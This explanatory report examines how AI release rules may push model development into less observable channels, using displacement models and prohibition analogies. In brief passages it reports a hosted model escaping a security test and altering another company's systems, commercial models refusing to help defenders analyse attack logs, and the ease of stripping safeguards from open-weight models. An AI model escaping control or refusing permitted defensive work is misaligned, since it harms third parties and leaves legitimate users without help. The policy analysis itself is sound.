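# How regulating model releases shifts AI development toward less observable channels

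## What release rules cover and where AI development can move

A release rule is a legal duty or ban that applies when someone publishes an artificial intelligence (AI) model or offers it to users. The European Union, California, New York and China all have laws that work at least partly in this way, and since August 2026 the United States government has asked some AI companies to submit models for testing before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the approach to product law, where obligations begin when a product enters the market because lawmakers expect the risk to come from outside users. Regulating at release is also practical for officials because release happens in public.

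Some of the activity that a release rule discourages stops, and some may continue elsewhere. A company can keep a model for its own staff, a hobbyist can alter a downloaded model and show it to nobody, and a website can serve the same model from a country that has no such rule. Officials, researchers and the public generally learn less about AI in these settings than about a product on open sale. Whether a release rule makes people safer depends on how much activity moves and how much harm it does once it is harder to observe.

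### Weights and the ways to use them

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful outputs. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and machines big enough to run the model can use it without its developer.

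The strongest models usually stay on their developers' servers. Customers get hosted access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that the provider can monitor this traffic, limit it, and block a user at any time. It can also change the model without notice.

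Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download but not necessarily the training data or code. According to NTIA, users can adapt these models in ways the developer never planned and run them on their own machines, so the developer neither controls nor sees what they do. The developer also cannot recall a model, because removing the files from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, does not delete the copies people already have. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can shut down.

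Having the files is not enough to run a model, though. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. People without that money rent machines from cloud companies, and regulators can serve orders on those companies. Small models need much less hardware. One with eight billion weights, derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, could run on a personal computer.

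Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A hospital might do it to teach a model medical terms, while someone else might do it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. It costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that stripping the safeguards from some open models takes minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped in this way how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not discuss whether the answer would have worked. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the provider keeps the weights and can watch what the customer does.

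Distillation copies a model's abilities without using its weights. A developer collects a larger model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them, often with some loss of quality. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), US officials have become more vocal in accusing Chinese companies of stealing American intellectual property this way. The distilled model has its own weights, so it keeps working if the provider withdraws the original.

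### Who can see what

Observability is how much regulators, researchers and the public can learn about a model and how people use it. Knowing one does not mean knowing the other, and the six main channels differ on both.

| Channel | Developer of the original model | Regulator | Outside researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Weights, requests and customer accounts | Published documents, reports that the law requires, and its own tests as a customer | Answers to their own questions; no weights and no view of other users | The product, its documentation and press coverage |
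| Open-weight release | The model, but almost nothing of its use | The whole model; use only where harm comes to light | The whole model, to test, alter and take apart; download counts | The same files, for people able to run them |
| Private fine-tune | Nothing if the tuner works from downloaded weights; a good deal if the tuner uses the developer's own service | Nothing without a complaint or an investigation | Nothing unless the tuner publishes it | At most a finished product, often with no sign of what lies behind it |
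| Leaked copy | Sometimes the fact of the leak; not who holds copies | The files, if it can get them; not who holds copies | The files, where they circulate openly | News of the leak, if anyone reports it |
| Offshore host | Little or nothing of the use | The public website; no logs, and little power to demand them | Answers from the service; not always which model produced them | The website |
| Internal deployment | Everything | What the law requires or the company volunteers | What the company discloses | What the company discloses |

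A researcher with enough hardware can run thousands of tests on an open-weight model, measure how quickly fine-tuning removes its safeguards, and repeat the experiment a year later on exactly the same version. The researcher can count downloads but cannot learn how people use the model afterward. The provider of a hosted model can record what every customer asks, while outside researchers see only the answers to their own questions. Other people learn what the provider knows about use only when it chooses to publish or a law compels it to.

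Moving from one channel to another can make some things easier to observe and others harder. When a developer publishes weights instead of selling hosted access, researchers can examine more of the model, but misuse becomes harder to investigate. Internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the organisation that built it, hides both the model and its use from outsiders. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as signals that a product on the market produces whether or not its maker cooperates. A model that only employees can use produces none of them. Private fine-tunes and offshore hosts are nearly as opaque, and the original developer usually cannot observe them either.

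People also choose unobserved channels for reasons other than evading a rule. NTIA gave health care and finance as fields where an organisation may want to run a model on its own machines to keep its data confidential. A rise in private use after a new rule is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the rule caused it.

### What triggers each rule

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to two events. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system, or a general-purpose model (one able to do many different tasks), available in the Union for the first time in the course of business. This applies whether or not anyone pays, so publishing weights for free download can count. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to a customer or for the supplier's own use. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some of the paperwork, except the most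 capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Because "putting into service" includes own use, the Act covers some internal systems, though Kwon and Casper find the boundary unclear.

Fine-tuners mostly fall outside the EU AI Act's duties on model providers. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

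California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework whether or not they release anything new. Releasing a new frontier model also requires a public report by the time outsiders can use it. Large developers must also submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, a requirement that Kwon and Casper criticise as vaguely worded.

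New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in coverage to California's law. According to Kwon and Casper's comparison, it adds a register of developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, but it applies only to activity connected to New York. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would be enforced only once a model is released externally. Of the American texts Kwon and Casper compared, it is the one a company could avoid most completely by keeping a model internal.

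China's main release rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures apply to services, so it is not clear that they cover a Chinese laboratory that posts weights for foreigners to download. Regulators can have a service offered from abroad blocked if it reaches Chinese users in breach of the rules. Labelling rules for AI-made content, in force since September 2025, also apply to online service providers.

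The US federal government has no general release rule that binds developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is secret. Officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

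The order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's June decision to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. MacCarthy calls the process voluntary in name only, since a company that declines to cooperate may face export controls.

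On 4 August officials showed companies the framework that the order had called for. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the main terms. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Review takes place in the 30 days before release, when the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it, and the company's employees have only limited access. The limit on employee access also restricts internal use, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes, though only for a month. Officials also encouraged companies to send versions close to the public one, so the review does not cover the preceding months, when a company may already be using the model internally.

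The US framework for reviewing frontier models exempts open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describe the exemption as covering models made by US companies. Axios reported a general exclusion, along with a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. The difference matters little for Chinese developers, because the framework depends on companies wanting Washington's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

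The exemption gives the lightest treatment to the one kind of release that a developer cannot undo. A company that hosts a model with strong hacking skills faces a month of review, and can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If it published the weights instead, it would face no review and could not withdraw them. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting that decision excuse it from testing. The example illustrates how the exemption works, but it is not evidence that Meta was trying to avoid review.

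Observers disagreed about whether the framework would push customers toward closed models or Chinese ones. Fortune reported that makers of open models worried businesses would turn to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported a prediction that unpredictable restrictions on American models would send businesses and governments to Chinese alternatives. All three are guesses made when the framework was only days old.

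Open-weight models may not stay exempt. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reported that officials told companies at the August briefings that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's sources expected that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

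The most recent American arrangement applies to AI companies whether or not they release their models. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories promised internal controls and independent audits, and Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the pact fairly. Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,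 adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing and that the pledges remain voluntary, so a signatory could still break them.

None of these triggers fits a leaked copy well, because the developer never chose to release it and the people passing it around have usually not identified themselves. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers who put models on the European market, including offshore hosts, but European authorities can collect a fine only from a company with money or staff where they can act.

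### Displacement, deterrence and diffusion of benefits

Criminologists have long studied what happens when authorities make an activity harder in one place, and their terms apply here. Deterrence means the activity ends because people fear a penalty or no longer find it worth the trouble. Displacement means it moves to another place, product or channel. If a rule leads 100 people to stop publishing a dangerous kind of fine-tune, and 60 of them stop making it while 40 continue in private, the displacement rate is 40 per cent.

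A rule can also have benefits beyond what it covers. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd called this a "diffusion of benefits" in 1994, after finding that crime often fell in places that a prevention measure had not targeted. The same would happen if an AI company built safety tests to satisfy European law and then ran them on the models it sells elsewhere. An evaluation that counts displacement but not these benefits will make a rule seem worse than it is.

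The two sides of the debate over open-weight models disagree mainly about who would move to less observable channels under a ban. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whose view MacCarthy quotes and disputes, holds that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad" downloaded the files. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all within reach of US law, and that a model available only underground would be as unattractive to ordinary businesses as anything else on the dark web. Both could be right, because a ban might remove a dangerous model from nearly all ordinary use and still leave it with the few people most likely to do harm with it. In that case, a low displacement rate would not be very reassuring.

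The effect of a release rule also depends on what displaced activity does after it moves. A user who switches from a hosted service to a stripped-down private copy escapes the provider's filters and logs, and the provider can no longer stop them by closing their account. Other people also lose the chance to notice a danger early and respond. But the rule also deters some misuse and may have benefits beyond its target. The test for any release rule is whether it prevents more harm than the activity it pushes out of sight adds.

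## Models of when a release rule raises or lowers harm

Suppose people do something in the open, such as publishing fine-tunes on a model-sharing site, and a new rule discourages it. What happens to total harm depends on six quantities:

- *U* is the amount of visible activity before the rule. The unit can be one user, one fine-tune or one month of use, so long as it means the same thing in the visible channel and the hidden one.
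- *r* is the share of that activity that leaves the visible channel.
- *d* is the displacement rate, the share of the departing activity that carries on out of sight.
- *h*<sub>v</sub> is the harm that one visible unit causes.
- *h*<sub>h</sub> is the harm that one hidden unit causes.
- *w* is the warning value, the harm that one visible unit prevents because other people notice a danger and respond.

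### The break-even displacement rate

Before the rule, each visible unit does *h*<sub>v</sub> of harm and prevents *w*, so net harm is *U* × (*h*<sub>v</sub> − *w*). After the rule, *U* × (1 − *r*) units stay visible, and *U* × *r* × *d* units carry on in hiding, where each does *h*<sub>h</sub> of harm and warns nobody. Subtracting the first total from the second gives:

change in harm = *U* × *r* × (*d* × *h*<sub>h</sub> − *h*<sub>v</sub> + *w*)

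Harm rises when the bracket is positive, which happens when

*d* > (*h*<sub>v</sub> − *w*) / *h*<sub>h</sub>

The right-hand side is the break-even displacement rate. It does not include *U* or *r* because they affect only the size of the change in harm, not its direction. A regulator who finds that 90 per cent of some activity has disappeared from public sites still does not know whether the rule has reduced harm.

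In a hypothetical example, a site has 1,000 units of an activity, and a rule drives away 60 per cent of them. Each visible unit causes 1 point of harm, and each hidden unit causes 2, because nobody filters it or can shut it down. If visible units have no warning value, the rule breaks even when 50 per cent of the departing units continue in hiding. If each visible unit has a warning value of 0.2 points, the break-even rate drops to 40 per cent. In that second case, net harm falls by 120 points if 30 per cent of the 600 departing units continue in hiding, and rises by 120 points if half of them do.

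The table gives the break-even rate for other invented values, always with 1 point of harm per visible unit.

| Harm per hidden unit | No warning value | Warning value 0.2 | Warning value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 160% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 10% |

A break-even rate above 100 per cent means that the rule lowers harm even if all the activity moves. This can happen because hidden channels are often slower or harder to use. Someone who loses a hosted model may have to use a weaker one on a home computer, or rent processors and set up the software alone. If that cuts the harm per unit to 0.5, and the warning value is 0.2, harm still falls by 180 points when all 600 units move.

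If the warning value is greater than the harm, the break-even rate is negative, and the rule does damage even if the activity simply stops. This might be true of public safety testing. A researcher who publishes a way around a model's safeguards helps misusers somewhat, but may prevent more harm by prompting the developer to fix the weakness.

Warning value probably does not grow in proportion to visible activity, although the formula assumes it does. The tenth report of the same weakness is less useful than the first, so a rule that removes 60 per cent of visible activity may remove much less than 60 per cent of the warning value. The loss may also be greater than 60 per cent if the people who leave are those doing something new.

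The formula counts only harm, so it leaves out the benefit lost when useful work stops. One can include this loss by adding the lost benefit per unit to *w*. If each departing unit in the example had also produced 0.3 points of benefit, and all of it were lost in the move, the break-even rate would fall from 40 to 25 per cent. If half of that benefit survived, the calculation would need another term.

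### When the people who move are the dangerous ones

The formula uses averages, which can mislead if the users who move to less observable channels differ from those who stop. Suppose that 570 of the 600 departing users do no harm and the other 30 do 20 points each, so the average is still 1 point. The 570 harmless users stop, while the 30 harmful ones move and do twice as much damage where nobody can see them. The displacement rate is only 5 per cent, but harm doubles from 600 points to 1,200.

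The formula gives the right answer here as long as *h*<sub>h</sub> is the average for the people who moved. That average is 40 points, so the break-even rate is 2.5 per cent.

Some dangerous users may never have used the visible channel. A person planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a hosted service that keeps logs, with or without a release rule. Such people are not part of *U*, and a rule that drives users out of the visible channel does not displace them. The 30 harmful units matter only if they were visible before the rule.

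### Whom withholding delays

Displacement also takes time, and some people manage it faster than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory that has built a model useful for both attack and defence, for example in computer security. The laboratory can choose among four policies:

- It can keep the model on its own servers and control access.
- It can give selected defenders an early copy and publish the weights later.
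- It can publish the weights at once with safeguards built in.
- It can publish them at once with hardly any restrictions.

Commey distinguishes three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for a substitute but often have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic misusers have few skills and little money, and mostly use whatever is easy to get.

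In the model, adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate λ<sub>S</sub> and defenders at a constant rate λ<sub>D</sub>, so a searcher's chance of success in any short period doesn't depend on how long they have been looking. Commey's starting values are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These values are assumptions for illustration, not estimates from data.

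Withholding the weights gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. Under Commey's starting values, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute after one year. In the basic version of the model, publishing the weights gives everybody the capability, so it raises the chance of having it at the end of the year by about 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

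That comparison seems to favour release only if it leaves out opportunistic misusers. They have almost no way of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole capability, a gain of almost 100 points. This is the main argument for restriction. If a point of capability counted the same for every group, the gain to defenders would be 0.50 and the gain to the two groups of misusers would be 1.39. But a point does not count the same for every group. A skilled maintainer who can patch software for millions of people may do far more good than a bored teenager with a chatbot can do harm.

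Release can also help adversaries more when defenders are the ones who find substitutes faster. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. Commey gives a case where adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so release still helps adversaries slightly more than defenders.

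#### The threshold

Commey then asks how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before release becomes the better policy. In the simplest case, harm rises in proportion to capability, and withholding a model prevents harm by sophisticated adversaries only until they find a substitute. Commey discounts the future at 35 per cent a year, so early harm counts for more. If these adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95 a year, withholding prevents 0.35 / (0.95 + 0.35), or about 27 per cent, of the harm they would do if they had the model from the first day.

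Release also helps defenders and ordinary users, but it enables opportunistic misuse and nobody can undo it. Suppose these other effects add up to a net benefit worth 25 per cent of the adversaries' harm. Withholding is then slightly better at λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95, because 27 is more than 25. The two policies tie at λ<sub>S</sub> = 1.05, and release is better above that speed.

There is not always a threshold. If opportunistic misuse or the inability to undo a release does enough harm to outweigh the benefits, withholding is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits, net of those harms, exceed all the harm adversaries could do, release is better even when they have no substitutes.

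#### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a model early works only if they finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. At Commey's starting values, where selected defenders take an average of about five months to deploy protection, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time and a one-month head start about 18 per cent.

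If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Making the window longer barely helps, because adversaries usually finish first.

#### Which policy comes out best

Commey also runs a fuller version of the model, in which a large capability gap does disproportionate harm. At the starting values, the best policy is to give defenders the AI model 1.72 years early and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second, hosted access is well behind, and unrestricted weights are last.

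Other values change the order, and each of the four policies is best somewhere. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best | Conditions that favour it, other inputs at their starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse |
| Early access for defenders, then release | 31.3% | Fairly high opportunistic misuse |
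| Hosted access only | 18.3% | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow substitution by adversaries |
| Weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little opportunistic misuse |

The percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access is best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges, but with wider ranges it is best in 32.3 per cent, almost as often as safeguarded weights. A regulator cannot use the model to choose a policy without better numbers for the inputs.

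Commey's model shows that safeguards can be worth having even if experts can remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards immediately, but that the safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce legitimate users' defensive output by 13 per cent. On those assumptions, safeguarded weights are much better than unrestricted ones.

Commey's model has two limitations when applied to release rules. Commey treats adversaries' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent, but when a Chinese company publishes a strong open-weight model, both can download it on the same day. The gap between them would then come only from theft and other private routes, and from differences in who can afford to run the open-weight model. Commey's model also doesn't account separately for lost visibility. In the model, an adversary with a stolen copy is as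 dangerous as one with a published copy, although investigators may find one of them much harder to trace.

One can combine the two approaches by using the share of adversaries who have found a substitute as the displacement rate, which then grows over time. With λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95, that share reaches 40 per cent after about six and a half months. If all 600 departing units in the invented example, with its warning value of 0.2, came from such adversaries, the rule would reduce harm until then and increase it afterward. Cumulative harm would exceed what it would have been without the rule after about 14 months, so an evaluator who counted only the first year would find that the rule had reduced harm.

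A restriction on AI models slowed down defenders when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The restriction was a safeguard rather than a release rule, and one incident is not enough to tell how often this happens.

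### How a weak rule can make products less safe

In the calculations so far, activity that stays visible is as harmful as before. A rule may change how harmful it is by changing how much companies spend on safety. In the invented example, with a displacement rate of 30 per cent, the rule reduced harm by 120 points. That gain would disappear if each of the 400 units that stayed visible became 0.3 points more harmful.

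Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could happen. Their model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Safety is a number that starts at zero. The game goes as follows:

1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
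2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the model up to some level of safety.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final level of safety, and the companies divide it.

Either company can pull out, and then neither earns anything. Each company's cost is the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

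Suppose a product with a safety level of 1 earns revenue of 1, and the companies split the revenue evenly. With no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The generalist gets half of the 0.5 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it reaches without a rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must meet this requirement and can do so alone at a small profit, so the generalist spends nothing on safety. Its half of the revenue falls to 0.2, but its profit rises because it has no costs. The product ends up at 0.4, less safe than it was without the rule.

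If the companies split revenue evenly, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one a little above 0.5 makes the product safer. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. They prove that some minimum will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

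Setting a minimum for both companies can avoid the problem. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could have agreed to these levels without a law, but once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would have made more money by doing less than it had promised. The law makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues note might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

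The release rules now in force do not closely match the backfiring case. The EU and California put most of their duties on the company that trained the original model. China's Interim Measures are closer, because they apply to services. A Chinese laboratory could in theory leave safety to the companies that build services on its models. But several of the big laboratories, including Moonshot and Alibaba, also run services themselves and would have to do the safety work anyway.

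#### Choosing how much to release

In that model, a company that pulls out simply stops. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the generalist choose how much to release, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything, with no limits on use). If the release falls short of the regulator's definition of open source, the generalist pays a fixed penalty. The penalty represents the duties that open-source models are exempt from under a law such as the EU's AI Act.

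Companies with better models generally keep them closed, because they can earn enough from subscriptions without anyone else improving the model. Companies with weaker models often make them partly open so that specialists will adopt and improve them. The model's initial quality also determines whether a larger penalty or a stricter definition does more to change the company's choice.

A penalty on closed models can push a company toward publishing its weights or toward not releasing the model at all. In the game, a company that doesn't release its model earns nothing, but a real company can still deploy it internally for its own work. A company that wants to keep a useful tool from its competitors would also have less reason to publish the weights than it does in the game.

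### The costs of avoiding detection

People who break a rule usually spend money trying not to get caught. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that large fines and few inspections were the cheapest way to deter crime. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can pay to lower their chance of getting caught, because higher fines lead them to spend more on avoidance.

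*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) uses the term "detection avoidance principle" for the general point that a penalty discourages some people from breaking the law but gives the rest more reason to hide their violations. A longer sentence for securities fraud reduces fraud, but it also leads those who still commit fraud to conceal it more carefully. The money they spend on hiding it is a pure loss to society.

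In the break-even formula, a harsher penalty may lower the displacement rate, *d*, while raising the harm per hidden unit, *h*<sub>h</sub>. Suppose it cuts *d* from 50 to 40 per cent, but those who continue hide more carefully, which raises *h*<sub>h</sub> from 2 to 2.5. The product of *d* and *h*<sub>h</sub> is 1 in both cases, so the harsher penalty does not reduce harm.

Penalties for covering up an offense have the same weakness. Sanchirico explains that they discourage hiding, but give anyone who still hides something more reason to conceal the cover-up too. Sanchirico prefers to make concealment harder with investigations that exploit people's poor memories and the difficulty of keeping a conspiracy together. This suggests that release rules may have very different effects on different hidden channels. A company would struggle to keep a model secret if hundreds of employees used it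 every day, while a hobbyist working alone with downloaded weights has no colleagues who might reveal the work.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, apply similar reasoning to drugs. In their model, sellers compete, so the price of a drug equals the cost of supplying it, including the costs of evading the police and of being punished when caught. Stricter enforcement raises the price and reduces consumption. Whether the illegal industry grows or shrinks depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If the price rises by 10 per cent and buyers cut back by only 5 per cent, they spend about 5 per cent more. That money pays for more smuggling and hiding, so drug use falls but the industry grows.

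Estimates for drugs centre on about this level of response, though Becker and colleagues consider none of them reliable. Enforcement can also change who the suppliers are. When the United States banned alcohol, most legal brewers and distillers left the business, and people who were better at evading and bribing the police took over.

Becker and colleagues compare a ban on drugs with a tax on legal sales, where the government punishes only sellers who do not pay the tax. As long as paying the tax is slightly cheaper than hiding, sellers stay legal. The government can then raise the price as far as a ban would, without enforcing the law against a whole industry. They conclude that a tax could reduce drug use more than even a well-run ban.

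Duties to test a model or report on its safety resemble the tax, and a ban on publishing weights resembles prohibition. By this reasoning, a developer will comply with the duties if they are less burdensome than going underground. Similarly, Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that more users will stay where their activity can be checked if restrictions come with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Gomes expects users determined to avoid oversight to leave anyway.

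The comparison with drugs is limited because dealers have to make and smuggle every dose, so enforcement raises the cost of each one. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and once a file is circulating, punishing the person who first published it does little to raise the price for the next user. Processors are more like ordinary goods, so a government that can restrict access to them can still make hidden use of large models more expensive.

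Trying to stay within the law also burdens honest people. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* (Parker, 2007) points to the productive opportunities people give up because of a prohibition, which are hard to observe but may add up to a lot. Under a release rule, for example, a small developer might never publish a harmless model because the rule's boundaries are unclear.

### What nobody has measured

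Researchers have measured displacement rates for other activities, such as visits to blocked websites, but nobody has measured one for an AI release rule. For AI, Gomes offers only indirect evidence. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence of employees using prohibited public AI tools. That is a share of organisations, not of AI use, so many employees may still have obeyed the ban. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people get around export controls, but not what fraction of the blocked trade got through.

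There are no good figures for harm per unit in either channel, or for warning value. To estimate warning value, regulators would need to know how often someone spotted a danger because a model was public, and what would have happened if nobody had. It is also unknown how AI users would respond to higher costs, so the argument that illegal industries grow under enforcement may or may not apply to AI.

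Some evidence on substitution speed comes from comparing open-weight and closed models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the general gap at less than a year. These figures measure the time between two releases, so they do not show how long a particular criminal group or hospital needs to get a substitute working, which Commey's rates represent.

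Commey lists that among six unmeasured quantities. The other five are the time defenders need to find a substitute, the delay between getting a model and having protection in place, the harm done by attackers who could act only because of a public release, the extra defensive work that wider access would produce, and how often a provider's controls block legitimate work.

The number of newly enabled attackers may be the most useful of these to measure first. From the slowest quarter of the adversary speeds Commey tried to the fastest, the share of cases where hosted access was the best policy fell from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. Across the range of opportunistic misuse, it rose from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent. In this model, the choice depends more on how many people would do harm with a capability they couldn't otherwise get than on whether foreign states and criminal groups would get it anyway, which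 is often the focus of debates about open weights.

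## Measured effects of drug and alcohol prohibition

Economists have spent decades estimating what happens when a government or company takes away a drug that people still want. Because they cannot count illegal sales directly, they use deaths, arrests, treatment records and surveys to compare places or years with and without the restriction.

### Alcohol in the United States

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. Because there were no public records of illegal sales, Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It hardly changed immediately after repeal and took roughly a decade to return to its pre-Prohibition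 level.

The ban closed almost all of the legal trade, so these percentages are roughly displacement rates. By the break-even formula, ignoring any warning value, a ban with a 30 per cent displacement rate lowers harm unless an illegal drink is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a legal one. At 65 per cent, that threshold falls to about 1.5 times. Judging Prohibition on its first two years would have greatly overrated it.

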